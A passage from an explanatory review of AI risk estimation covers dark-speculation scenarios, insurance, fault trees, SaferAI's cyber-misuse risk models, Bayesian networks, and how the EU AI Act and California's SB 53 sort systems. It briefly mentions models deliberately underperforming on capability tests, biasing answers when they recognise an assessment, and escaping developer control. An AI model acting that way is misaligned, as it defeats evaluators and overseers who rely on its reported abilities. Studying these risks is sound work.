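Uncertainty doesn't justify leaving AI alone either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the chance of extinction. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander agreed, but thought the policies should also help if the risk were high.

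This reply is right that somebody has to make a judgement, but the median of a survey may be a poor one, and people may misunderstand it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. For Narayanan and Kapoor, an optimist's figure would be about a thousand times lower. A probability is most useful when the forecaster also gives a range and reasons, so that an official can see what evidence would change the estimate.

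### Inventing disasters and pricing them

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to work on the incomplete list and the missing probabilities together. American insurers already do something similar under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, where they have to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. One request described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, in specified wind conditions. The insurers had to estimate the property damage, the business interruption and the medical claims of workers in the area.

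"Dark speculation" would apply the same idea to AI. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurance company, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. The agency combines these figures with estimates for past disasters, publishes the result and starts on a new story, so each round adds an event that had not been imagined before.

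Suppose the underwriters think a failure of the power grid would occur once in 200 years and cost $400 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare their method with that of an analyst who does not speculate and has only some chance of noticing each imagined danger. If that chance is 25%, the analyst will leave out $1.5 billion of the $2 billion on average.

But that shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. If the failure would occur once in 2,000 years, the true figure is $0.2 billion, and the analyst's average of $0.5 billion is closer to it than the underwriters' $2 billion. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated losses, but in that part of their model the errors average zero. They also consider underwriters who are too anxious. Their main protection against exaggeration is to keep the two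 jobs separate, so the underwriters can be sceptical of a frightening story.

The terrorism exercise is a weaker precedent than it seems, because it mainly asks insurers how much an attack would cost. Insurers know what buildings are worth and how many people work in them, but they have no comparable records for estimating how likely the attack is, and for AI the likelihood is harder to estimate than the cost. Describing the attack in more detail makes the loss easier to estimate but the event less probable. A bomb at exactly that corner and hour is extremely unlikely, so insurers would have to decide which attacks count as similar and estimate how often any of them would occur.

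The method also cannot account for dangers that nobody thinks of. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may keep inventing variations on familiar disasters, and recommend using varied teams. They also concede that real catastrophes may cluster or trigger each other, while their model treats them as independent. Publishing the stories could help attackers, and a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions that people had not prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, though outsiders could not then check the estimates based on them.

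The stories may be valuable even if the probability estimates are poor. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker uses an AI model to help make a poison and spreads it on the New York subway. Writing out the steps shows where someone could interrupt the attack, for example by monitoring suspicious requests to the model or checking laboratories for missing supplies. A security service can act on that without knowing whether the chance of the attack is one in a thousand or one in a million.

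### What an insurance premium can show

An insurer that sells cover against AI accidents has a reason to estimate the risk carefully, because it loses money if it sets the price too low. Carpenter and colleagues note that companies have already entered this market. They also cite a review of cyberattack insurance, the closest existing market, which found that insurers' methods rely almost entirely on past events. Such methods can work for common claims, but they don't help estimate the probability of unprecedented harm.

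A premium is also evidence only about the losses the policy covers. Suppose an insurer charges $2 million a year to cover up to $100 million of damage by an AI system. Leaving aside costs and profit, that premium is fair if the chance of a full claim is 2%. But the insurer would pay $100 million whether the accident cost $100 million or $100 billion, so the premium gives no information about how far the damage might exceed the limit.

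An insurer's refusal to cover AI is just as hard to interpret. The insurer may think that accidents are likely, or that nobody can estimate how likely they are. It may also refuse even if it can estimate the average loss quite well, because a fault in one widely used model could make thousands of customers claim on the same day.

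## How do quantitative risk models reach a number, and how far can it be trusted?

An underwriter who has a detailed disaster scenario still needs a way to turn it into a number. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. There had been too few meltdowns to estimate their rate directly, so, like aircraft engineers, they counted smaller failures and combined the results. Risk models for AI borrow this idea. A risk model is an explicit account of the steps from hazard to harm, often with a probability for each.

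### Fault trees and event trees

Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. An event tree is a diagram that starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an unwanted result and traces it back to the failures that could cause it. It joins failures with AND where they must happen together and with OR where any one is enough.

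Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 10 years. It then relies on a generator and, if that fails, on batteries. In the event tree, the core overheats only on the branch where both fail. A fault tree for the generator shows that it fails if the engine does not start or the diesel is contaminated. If each has a 1% chance, the generator fails about 2% of the time (1 − 0.99²). If the batteries fail 5% of the time, the core will overheat about once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05). Engineers can check the inputs by testing generators and batteries, but they cannot observe the reactor for 10,000 years to check the result.

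This works only if engineers can list the ways the plant might fail. They usually can't do this for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an electricity grid consists of generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody has managed to divide a modern neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of open complaints might close them all unread. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

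### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Most quantitative risk models for AI therefore start from scenarios that people choose, rather than from a list of parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, sets out six steps for building such a model. The researchers developed the method on cyberattacks. They think it should also work for weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they don't claim this for diffuse harms such as lost jobs.

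The first step is to choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, the researchers use lists that give 560 combinations, so they keep a small set of plausible ones, favouring attacks that have been common and those where AI could make a difference.

In the second step, analysts break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate. For a deliberate attack there are four:

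expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Analysts calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, so they have to judge how finely to divide the attack. Narrow stages are easier for experts to estimate and to match with benchmarks. But a list of specific ways into a network will leave some out. Experts may also picture different routes, so that their combined estimates describe an attack nobody would carry out.

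The third step is to estimate the baseline risk without AI and have an expert review the figures. To test the review, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for those three, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, who might have missed smaller errors.

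In an invented example of the arithmetic, 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year to extort money from companies, or 1,000 in total. Each attempt must pass three stages, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so 1 in 100 succeeds. That makes 10 successes a year, and at $1 million each, the expected damage is $10 million.

Now suppose AI tools attract more gangs and speed up their work, so the gangs make 2,000 attempts. The tools don't help with the first stage but raise the other two chances to 0.3 and 0.15. The chance of success is then 0.0225, which gives 45 successes and $45 million of damage. No input has more than doubled, but the total is 4.5 times as high (2 × 1.5 × 1.5). The marginal risk is $35 million a year.

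The new inputs in this example are invented. A real assessment has to get them from evidence about AI, in the fourth and fifth steps. The analysts first choose an indicator for each input, usually a benchmark, because benchmarks are cheap to run on every new AI model. They rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they then ask experts to estimate a criminal group's chance of completing this stage if the group had full access to an AI model that could reliably do that task but nothing harder.

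The experts follow the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their reasons as a group and answer again, and the analysts combine the second set of answers. One risk model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work. The result depends heavily on their estimates, because no data link benchmark scores to rates of real crime, and benchmarks have their own weaknesses.

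### Turning opinions into a range

In the last step, the analysts turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution. They use a Beta distribution for the chance of completing a stage. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b, and its mean is a ÷ (a + b). With a = 2 and b = 8, the mean is 0.2 and 90% of the probability lies between about 0.04 and 0.43. With a = 20 and b = 80, the mean is still 0.2, but the range narrows to about 0.14 to 0.27. An unsure expert and a confident one can therefore give the same best estimate, but the unsure expert's curve will be wider.

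Quantities such as damage have no natural upper limit, so the analysts model them with a related curve called PERT. Its mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. The analysts fit the lowest and highest values to the expert's range. If the damage per attack is most likely $0.5 million but could be from $0.2 million to $4 million, the mean is $1.03 million, about twice the most likely value.

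A computer then combines the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves and calculates the yearly damage, then repeats this many times. In the invented case, one run might have 1,600 attempts, chances of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, and damage of $0.8 million per success, for a total of $16 million. The next might have 2,600 attempts, chances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and damage of $1.5 million per success, for a total of $187 million. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the experts are.

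That spread reflects uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year. An attack that happens once in 20 years and costs $1 billion has an average cost of $50 million a year, but no single year will cost $50 million. The researchers also warn that their method probably underestimates risks with rare, enormous losses, and recommend modelling these separately.

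### Nine scenarios for cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They counted only economic damage. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

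Their indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best AI of autumn 2025, which could do 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that could do all the tasks. AI models have since improved a great deal, so the first level no longer describes the best models.

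The expected damage was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and significantly higher still with the hypothetical AI. The increases came mainly from more attacks in some scenarios, and mainly from a higher chance of success or more damage per attack in others. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also found that these experts often gave much narrower ranges than those in the baseline, and with a PERT curve that alone lowers the mean. If the highest value in the earlier example falls from $4 million to $1 million and the best guess stays at $0.5 million, the mean drops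 from $1.03 million to $0.53 million. Some of the apparent reduction may therefore come from how the language model expressed uncertainty.

The researchers could compare human and simulated experts directly on the small-company scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, or about an eleventh of the human figure. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could therefore differ by more than a factor of ten.

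The human experts had difficulties too. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Experts who took disagreement seriously might give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range was 0.8 for one expert but 0.08 for another.

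Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the tenfold gap is reason enough to agree. Two assumptions also push the figures up: that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities despite any safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. But at least one prediction is specific enough to check. In one scenario, an AI that could do all the BountyBench tasks would increase the number of ransomware attacks per group enough for security companies to notice.

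### When the stages succeed or fail together

Multiplying probabilities can give the wrong answer even when each one is right. Suppose an attack has three stages, and the chance of completing each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, depending on how good the attacker's AI tools are. The average chance at each stage is 0.2, so if the stages are independent, the expected chance of completing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. But if good tools help with every stage, the three chances are either all 0.1 or all 0.3, and the expected chance of completing all three is (0.001 + 0.027) ÷ 2 = 0.014, or 75% higher. With 1,000 attempts a year and a loss of $1 million per success, the expected annual loss is $14 million instead of $8 million.

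An attacker who succeeds at one stage of a real attack is probably more likely to succeed at the others, since an AI model that is good at one kind of programming tends to be good at others. One solution, which Murray and colleagues used, is to ask experts for the chance of completing each stage given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. In the example, an attacker who has passed the first stage has a 75% chance of having good tools, so the chance of passing the second stage is 0.25. After two successes, the chance of passing the third is 0.28. Multiplying 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.28 gives the correct chance of passing all three stages, 0.014.

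But experts would have to make this adjustment in their heads, and one who gave 0.2 every time would bring back the error. The method also leaves out some connections, such as the one between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although more people would presumably try an attack that had become easier. Linking everything is impractical because the number of possible connections grows quickly as inputs are added. Jackson and colleagues note that a risk model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs to consider and one with 10 inputs has 45. Most current models treat the inputs as independent.

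A shared error in the evidence is harder to correct. If testers failed to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model scored badly on purpose, every estimate based on those scores would be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that, once analysts include this possibility, it could matter more than any other input.

### Three other methods

Other researchers have proposed methods that produce different kinds of result.

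| Method | What it produces | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* | A range for the average yearly damage in each scenario | The scenarios are representative, and experts can translate benchmark scores into real effects |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI (Wisakanto and colleagues) | A report card with risk levels in broad bands | The categories cover the important hazards, and assessors can put each risk in roughly the right band |
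| Bayesian networks for risk thresholds | The probability that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable | The diagram shows the right connections, and someone keeps it up to date |
| *CENTRY* | Continually updated risk ratings for a system's data, hardware and models | The system's behaviour reveals its risks, and someone has defined harm and acceptable limits |

Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect, rather than start with a few chosen attacks. The assessors trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. This should reveal dangers that nobody has written a scenario about, including those caused by the system's incompetence. The drawback, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk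 Modeling*, is that the number of scenarios could be overwhelming.

To estimate likelihood, assessors multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If these are 0.9, 0.01 and 0.1, the result is 0.0009. Wisakanto and colleagues think such figures should not be taken literally when there is little data, so they use bands that each cover a factor of about ten. Another assessor who chose 0.5, 0.02 and 0.05 would get 0.0005, which falls in the same band if the band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The two assessors can therefore agree on the band while disagreeing about each of the three chances. But an estimate of 0.0011 would fall in the next band up, so small disagreements still matter near the edges, as they do in a risk matrix.

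*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written scam emails, and each arrow shows that one variable affects the chances of another. When analysts enter new evidence at one node, the probabilities change throughout the network. SaferAI's method also uses a Bayesian network, but a simplified one built around separate attacks. Jackson and colleagues want theirs to represent everything that determines whether a risk has crossed a threshold, including defences.

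Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that criminals have obtained a powerful new AI tool. They put the chance that the risk is intolerable at 30% if criminals have the tool and 2% if they do not, so the overall chance is 7.6% (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02). The number of attacks then doubles. The analysts had put the chance of this at 60% if criminals had the tool and 10% if they did not, so the chance that criminals have it rises to 60% (0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1)). The chance that the risk is intolerable rises to 18.8% (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02). A company could have agreed in advance to stop a release if that chance passed 15%.

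A network can also combine expert opinion with data. Analysts can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a set number of past cases. If an expert says that 20% of attacks succeed, and the analysts give this the weight of 10 cases, it counts as 2 successes in 10. If they then observe 9 successes in 90 real attacks, the combined estimate is 11 in 100. The expert's opinion matters less as data accumulate, but when there are no data, the estimate depends entirely on it.

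Large networks are hard to fill in because a node with 10 yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues identify variables and sources of evidence for AI-assisted phishing but do not fill in a complete network, which would be difficult with the evidence they cite. For example, an industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020, but the count does not show how much of the increase was due to AI. Even a perfect network could not settle how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues consider a question for society rather than statistics.

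*CENTRY* is designed for systems already in use. It predicts how a system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the real interaction differs, and checks the system's data, hardware and models for the cause. It then updates its risk ratings and can restrict the part that seems responsible. For example, if a hospital chatbot's advice changed after an update, the model's risk rating might rise, and the hospital could go back to the old version.

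Each part of the system has a risk rating and a risk budget, and the system passes if the ratings add up to no more than the budgets. Suppose the budgets are 4 for data, 2 for hardware and 4 for models, and the ratings are 5, 1 and 3. The system passes because the ratings total 9 and the budgets total 10, even though data exceeds its own budget.

*CENTRY* offers mathematical guarantees, such as that a system will stay within its budget, but each holds only under stated assumptions. The method infers risk from behaviour and never observes harm directly, so someone must first work out what a rating of 5 means in injuries or dollars. *CENTRY* calls its three-part division a "deliberately restricted first approximation", and it leaves out human oversight and outside tools unless someone adds them. Continual updating suits faults that show up in everyday behaviour. It would help much less with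 a system that behaves normally until it causes a disaster, because there would be nothing unusual to learn from beforehand.

### Missing scenarios and false precision

All of these methods can miss dangers, which is why some experts at the workshop on risk modelling regarded current totals as lower bounds. Where an attacker has several ways to complete a stage, SaferAI's method also counts only those that the analysts listed. Engineers usually add a "leak" term, a small probability for unlisted causes, but the researchers set it to zero for simplicity. If the listed ways have a combined chance of 0.10 and the unlisted ones 0.05, the true chance is 0.145, and the estimate of 0.10 is almost a third too low.

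The researchers reply that entirely new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, the period they aim to cover. This argument is reasonable for common crimes but weaker for an estimate still in use two years later. Jackson and colleagues argue more generally in a workshop paper that an incomplete total can still show which known attacks matter most. An incomplete total cannot show that the whole risk is below a legal limit, because that requires an upper bound.

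Another criticism is that detailed models look more accurate than they are. If the estimate at every stage of a ten-stage model is 20% too high, multiplying them gives a result about six times the correct value (1.2¹⁰). With three stages, the result is about 1.7 times the correct value. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but experts who share a mistaken belief about AI will tend to err in the same direction. Participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justified more complex models.

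Defenders of detailed models answer that the detail shows people where they disagree. Two experts who put the yearly damage at $10 million and $45 million may find that they agree about the first stage and the damage per attack, and differ only about the number of attempts and the last two stages. They can then look for evidence on those points. A vague statement that AI "significantly" increases the risk gives them nothing to check. This is a good argument for writing the stages down, but not for reporting the total to the nearest million, because modellers can use many stages and still report the result as "tens of millions".

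### Language models as experts

Using a language model to judge the dangers of language models seems circular. If AI companies' training has given the model mistaken ideas about what AI can do, those ideas will affect both the system being assessed and the assessment. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models might recognise what the questions are for and bias their answers.

The main reasons for using simulated experts are practical. Few people know both AI and cyberattacks well. The small-company scenario alone needed 50 estimates from each expert, with a range and reasons for every estimate, and nine scenarios need thousands. The SaferAI researchers also tested the simulated experts in several ways. In one test, the simulated experts made the same estimate from each of two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, and the answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points.

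That test shows consistency but not accuracy, since a scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is also consistent. The simulated experts were not always consistent either. They sometimes predicted that an AI able to do a harder task would help attackers less than one able to do only easier tasks, even though the researchers had told them that the more capable AI could do the easier tasks too. A second round of estimates, which usually improves human experts' answers, made no difference.

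Human experts are not a reliable standard either. In an earlier comparison, the simulated experts agreed closely with one of two human groups but not with the other. A more informative test would have both humans and language models predict the result of an experiment before anyone knows it. The experiment could be a trial in which people attempt a hacking task with and without AI. Until such tests are done, language models seem most useful for a first draft that shows which estimates matter enough to take to human experts.

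### When rankings survive and totals do not

Workshop participants expected the field to need several risk models. Analysts could build an ensemble of models with different assumptions and compare the results. Weather forecasters combine models this way and give more weight to those with better records. Analysts cannot yet weight models of AI catastrophes this way, because there are no outcomes to score them against. Agreement among the models is also weak evidence if they all rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

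But models that give different totals may still rank safeguards in the same order. In the earlier example, the invented gangs make 2,000 attempts and cause $45 million of damage a year. Safeguard A halves the chance of completing the last stage, which saves $22.5 million. Safeguard B prevents 30% of the attempts, which saves $13.5 million. If each successful attack really costs $10 million instead of $1 million, the savings are $225 million and $135 million, so A is still better even though the original total was too low by a factor of ten.

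The ranking stays the same because the error affects both safeguards equally, but the total still matters for deciding whether to buy either one. At $50 million a year, neither is worth buying under the first estimate, and both are under the second.

A ranking can also change if an error affects only one of the safeguards. For example, gangs that face safeguard A might complete the last stage in a way the analysts did not include. Analysts can calculate how much this would matter before they recommend A. In this case, A falls behind B if the gangs undo more than 40% of A's effect.

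## How do laws and company policies sort AI systems by risk?

A company can choose between two safeguards by ranking them, but a law has to state which systems its rules cover. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that 16 AI developers signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul all call for risk assessments but largely don't define the methods. To decide who must do what, legislators and companies sort AI systems by something easier to observe than risk.

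| Sorted by | Main examples | What stands in for risk | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The AI Act's tiers | The purpose that the provider declares | Before the system goes on sale |
| Computation | The AI Act's rule for large models, SB 53 | The number of operations used in training | Roughly, before training starts |
| Ability | Company safety frameworks | The results of capability tests | After testing |

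### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But a company finds its system's tier mostly by looking up the system's use in the Act's lists, and it does not have to estimate either the probability or the severity.

The top tier consists of banned uses. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists these uses, including social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, software that infers people's emotions at work or school. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of intolerable risk to treaties that prohibit chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines instead of managing their dangers.

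High-risk systems form the next tier. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. Others are used for purposes listed in the Act, in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life and show that it meets the Act's requirements before sale and again if they substantially change it. Below this tier, some systems are subject only to transparency rules, such as a requirement to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and the Act does not regulate the rest.

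The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the first bans took effect in February 2025 and most of the Act in August 2026. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. They did so partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and bought time without fixing the excessive demands on high-risk systems.

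### One sensor, two tiers

Critics object that the Act can put a medical device and a similar smartwatch in different tiers. Under EU law, a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Suppose two companies sell wristbands with the same pulse sensor and software. One markets its wristband for detecting heart disease, so an outside body has to check it and its AI counts as high-risk. The other markets its wristband as a fitness watch with a "wellness score" and makes no medical claims, so its AI doesn't count as high-risk. If wearers of either product skip the doctor because their results look good, the two carry much the same risk per wearer. The watch may well do more harm in total, because more people will buy it.

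The distinction makes some sense, since people probably rely more on a device marketed as detecting disease. Regulators can also act against a company whose advertising contradicts its label. But a tier based on the maker's intentions can miss harm that depends on what the wearer does.

Chatbots raise the same problem. A hospital chatbot designed to direct patients to the right level of care would probably be high-risk in the EU. If a patient describes the same chest pain to a general chatbot whose provider has declared no medical purpose, the high-risk rules probably don't apply, even though the advice could be just as wrong.

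The Act exempts a system in one of the listed uses from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. A program that sorts job applications by language might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. The provider, which has a financial interest in the answer, is the first to decide whether the risk is significant, and it has to document that judgement.

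### The test with 106 business systems

It is not always clear which risk tier an AI system belongs in. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under a draft of the EU's AI Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, but it could not classify the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

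The institute chose the systems from ordinary business functions, so its percentages do not describe all AI in Europe. The study is also out of date because legislators later added the exemption for narrow tasks, which may have settled some doubtful cases and created others. No equally broad test of the amended text appears to have been published by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether companies would find the sorting easier now.

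### Scenarios instead of categories

In *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023) and *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), Novelli, Casolari and colleagues argue that the Act's categories depend on broad fields of application, so they can be badly wrong about the risk of a particular system. They propose applying the categories to specific scenarios instead.

Their method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The assessor describes a real situation and examines four determinants of risk: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response (the measures people take against the risk). Each determinant has its own drivers. Poor training data might contribute to the hazard, and having no way to appeal might make rejected applicants more vulnerable. The assessor looks at how the drivers affect one another and how one type of risk can add to another. The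 assessor then uses a proportionality test, which courts use to weigh conflicting rights, to judge whether a restriction on the system would harm other values more than it would benefit the ones it protects.

Suppose a bakery and a national retailer use the same program to rank job applicants. The bakery's owner reads all 60 applications after the program ranks them. The retailer uses it to reject 50,000 people a year automatically, with no appeal. Hiring is on the Act's list, so both uses are high-risk. Under the scenario method, the retailer's use would still be high-risk, but the bakery's might not be.

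This describes the risk much better, but it brings back the difficulties that the lists avoid. Someone has to choose the scenarios, judge the drivers and weigh the values. A provider that sells one program to 500 employers cannot describe 500 workplaces, and if it describes only a few, it has a reason to choose those that resemble the bakery. Novelli and colleagues also suggest more modest uses for their method, such as judging whether a risk is "significant" under the exemption and helping organisations that use AI manage its risks. The method seems better suited to these tasks, because the lists have already reduced the number of systems and an employer knows its own workplace.

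### Counting operations

Sorting by use works poorly for general-purpose models, which have no single use, so the AI Act has separate rules for them. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations (additions and multiplications), the Act presumes that the model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society.

Engineers can estimate this number before they start. For each piece of text in the training data, called a token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model. The total is therefore roughly:

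operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's limit. The model's provider has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. However, the provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk if it is capable or widely used enough.

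SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times as high, defining a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws. In November 2026, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory standards, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

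### What California counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 is mainly about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

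The table applies this definition to some invented cases.

| Case | Would it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a poison that seriously injures 60 people | Yes | More than 50 people in one incident of a listed kind |
| The same help leads to 50 deaths and $900 million in damage | No | Both figures are just too low, and the law does not combine them |
| A chatbot's bad medical advice kills 300 people in separate conversations | No | There are 300 incidents, and bad advice is not a listed kind |
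| Criminals direct a model step by step through a cyberattack that destroys $3 billion of property | Probably not | Humans supervised the attack |
| An unsupervised agent steals $5 million from each of 400 companies | Unclear | The total is $2 billion, but a court might see 400 incidents |
| A government uses a model to censor 10 million people | No | The law counts deaths, injuries and property, not lost rights |

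A harm outside the definition can still be illegal under other laws, such as those on negligence or discrimination. But a company that followed SB 53 exactly could leave four of these six cases out of its assessment of catastrophic risk.

The definition also sets no minimum probability. Two companies could agree that their models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to 60 deaths and still disagree about whether that risk is "material".

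### Capable models below the limit

A limit on computation works only as long as dangerous models need a lot of it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relays a clarification that this figure includes training after the first stage, which SB 53 also counts.

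Those models are therefore not "frontier models" under California law, so the duty to publish a report on release does not apply to them. The law is meant for the most capable models, but it does not cover several of them. Anthropic may well still be covered, because "most" means that some of its models could be larger, and one model over the limit makes a company a frontier developer. The models could also be above the EU's limit, which is lower.

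Outsiders might not have noticed this. Kaplan said that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. According to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models in the research group Epoch AI's database have no computation estimate, including many of the newest leading models. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Regulators therefore need access to companies' own records to enforce a limit.

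A fixed limit on computation becomes less accurate over time in two ways. First, models use more computation. Our World in Data estimates that the computation used for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the amount used for a typical model rises from a tenth of the limit to the limit in about 19 months, so a growing number of unremarkable models will exceed it. Second, better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, an ability that initially took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ after one year and about 10²⁵ after three. Raising the limit would exclude more of the unremarkable models but miss more of the capable ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

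Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies pace development partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Raising that probability to 1/6 lowers the loss to about 1.79. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better methods. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make a model much more capable while keeping its loss above an agreed limit.

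### Thresholds of ability

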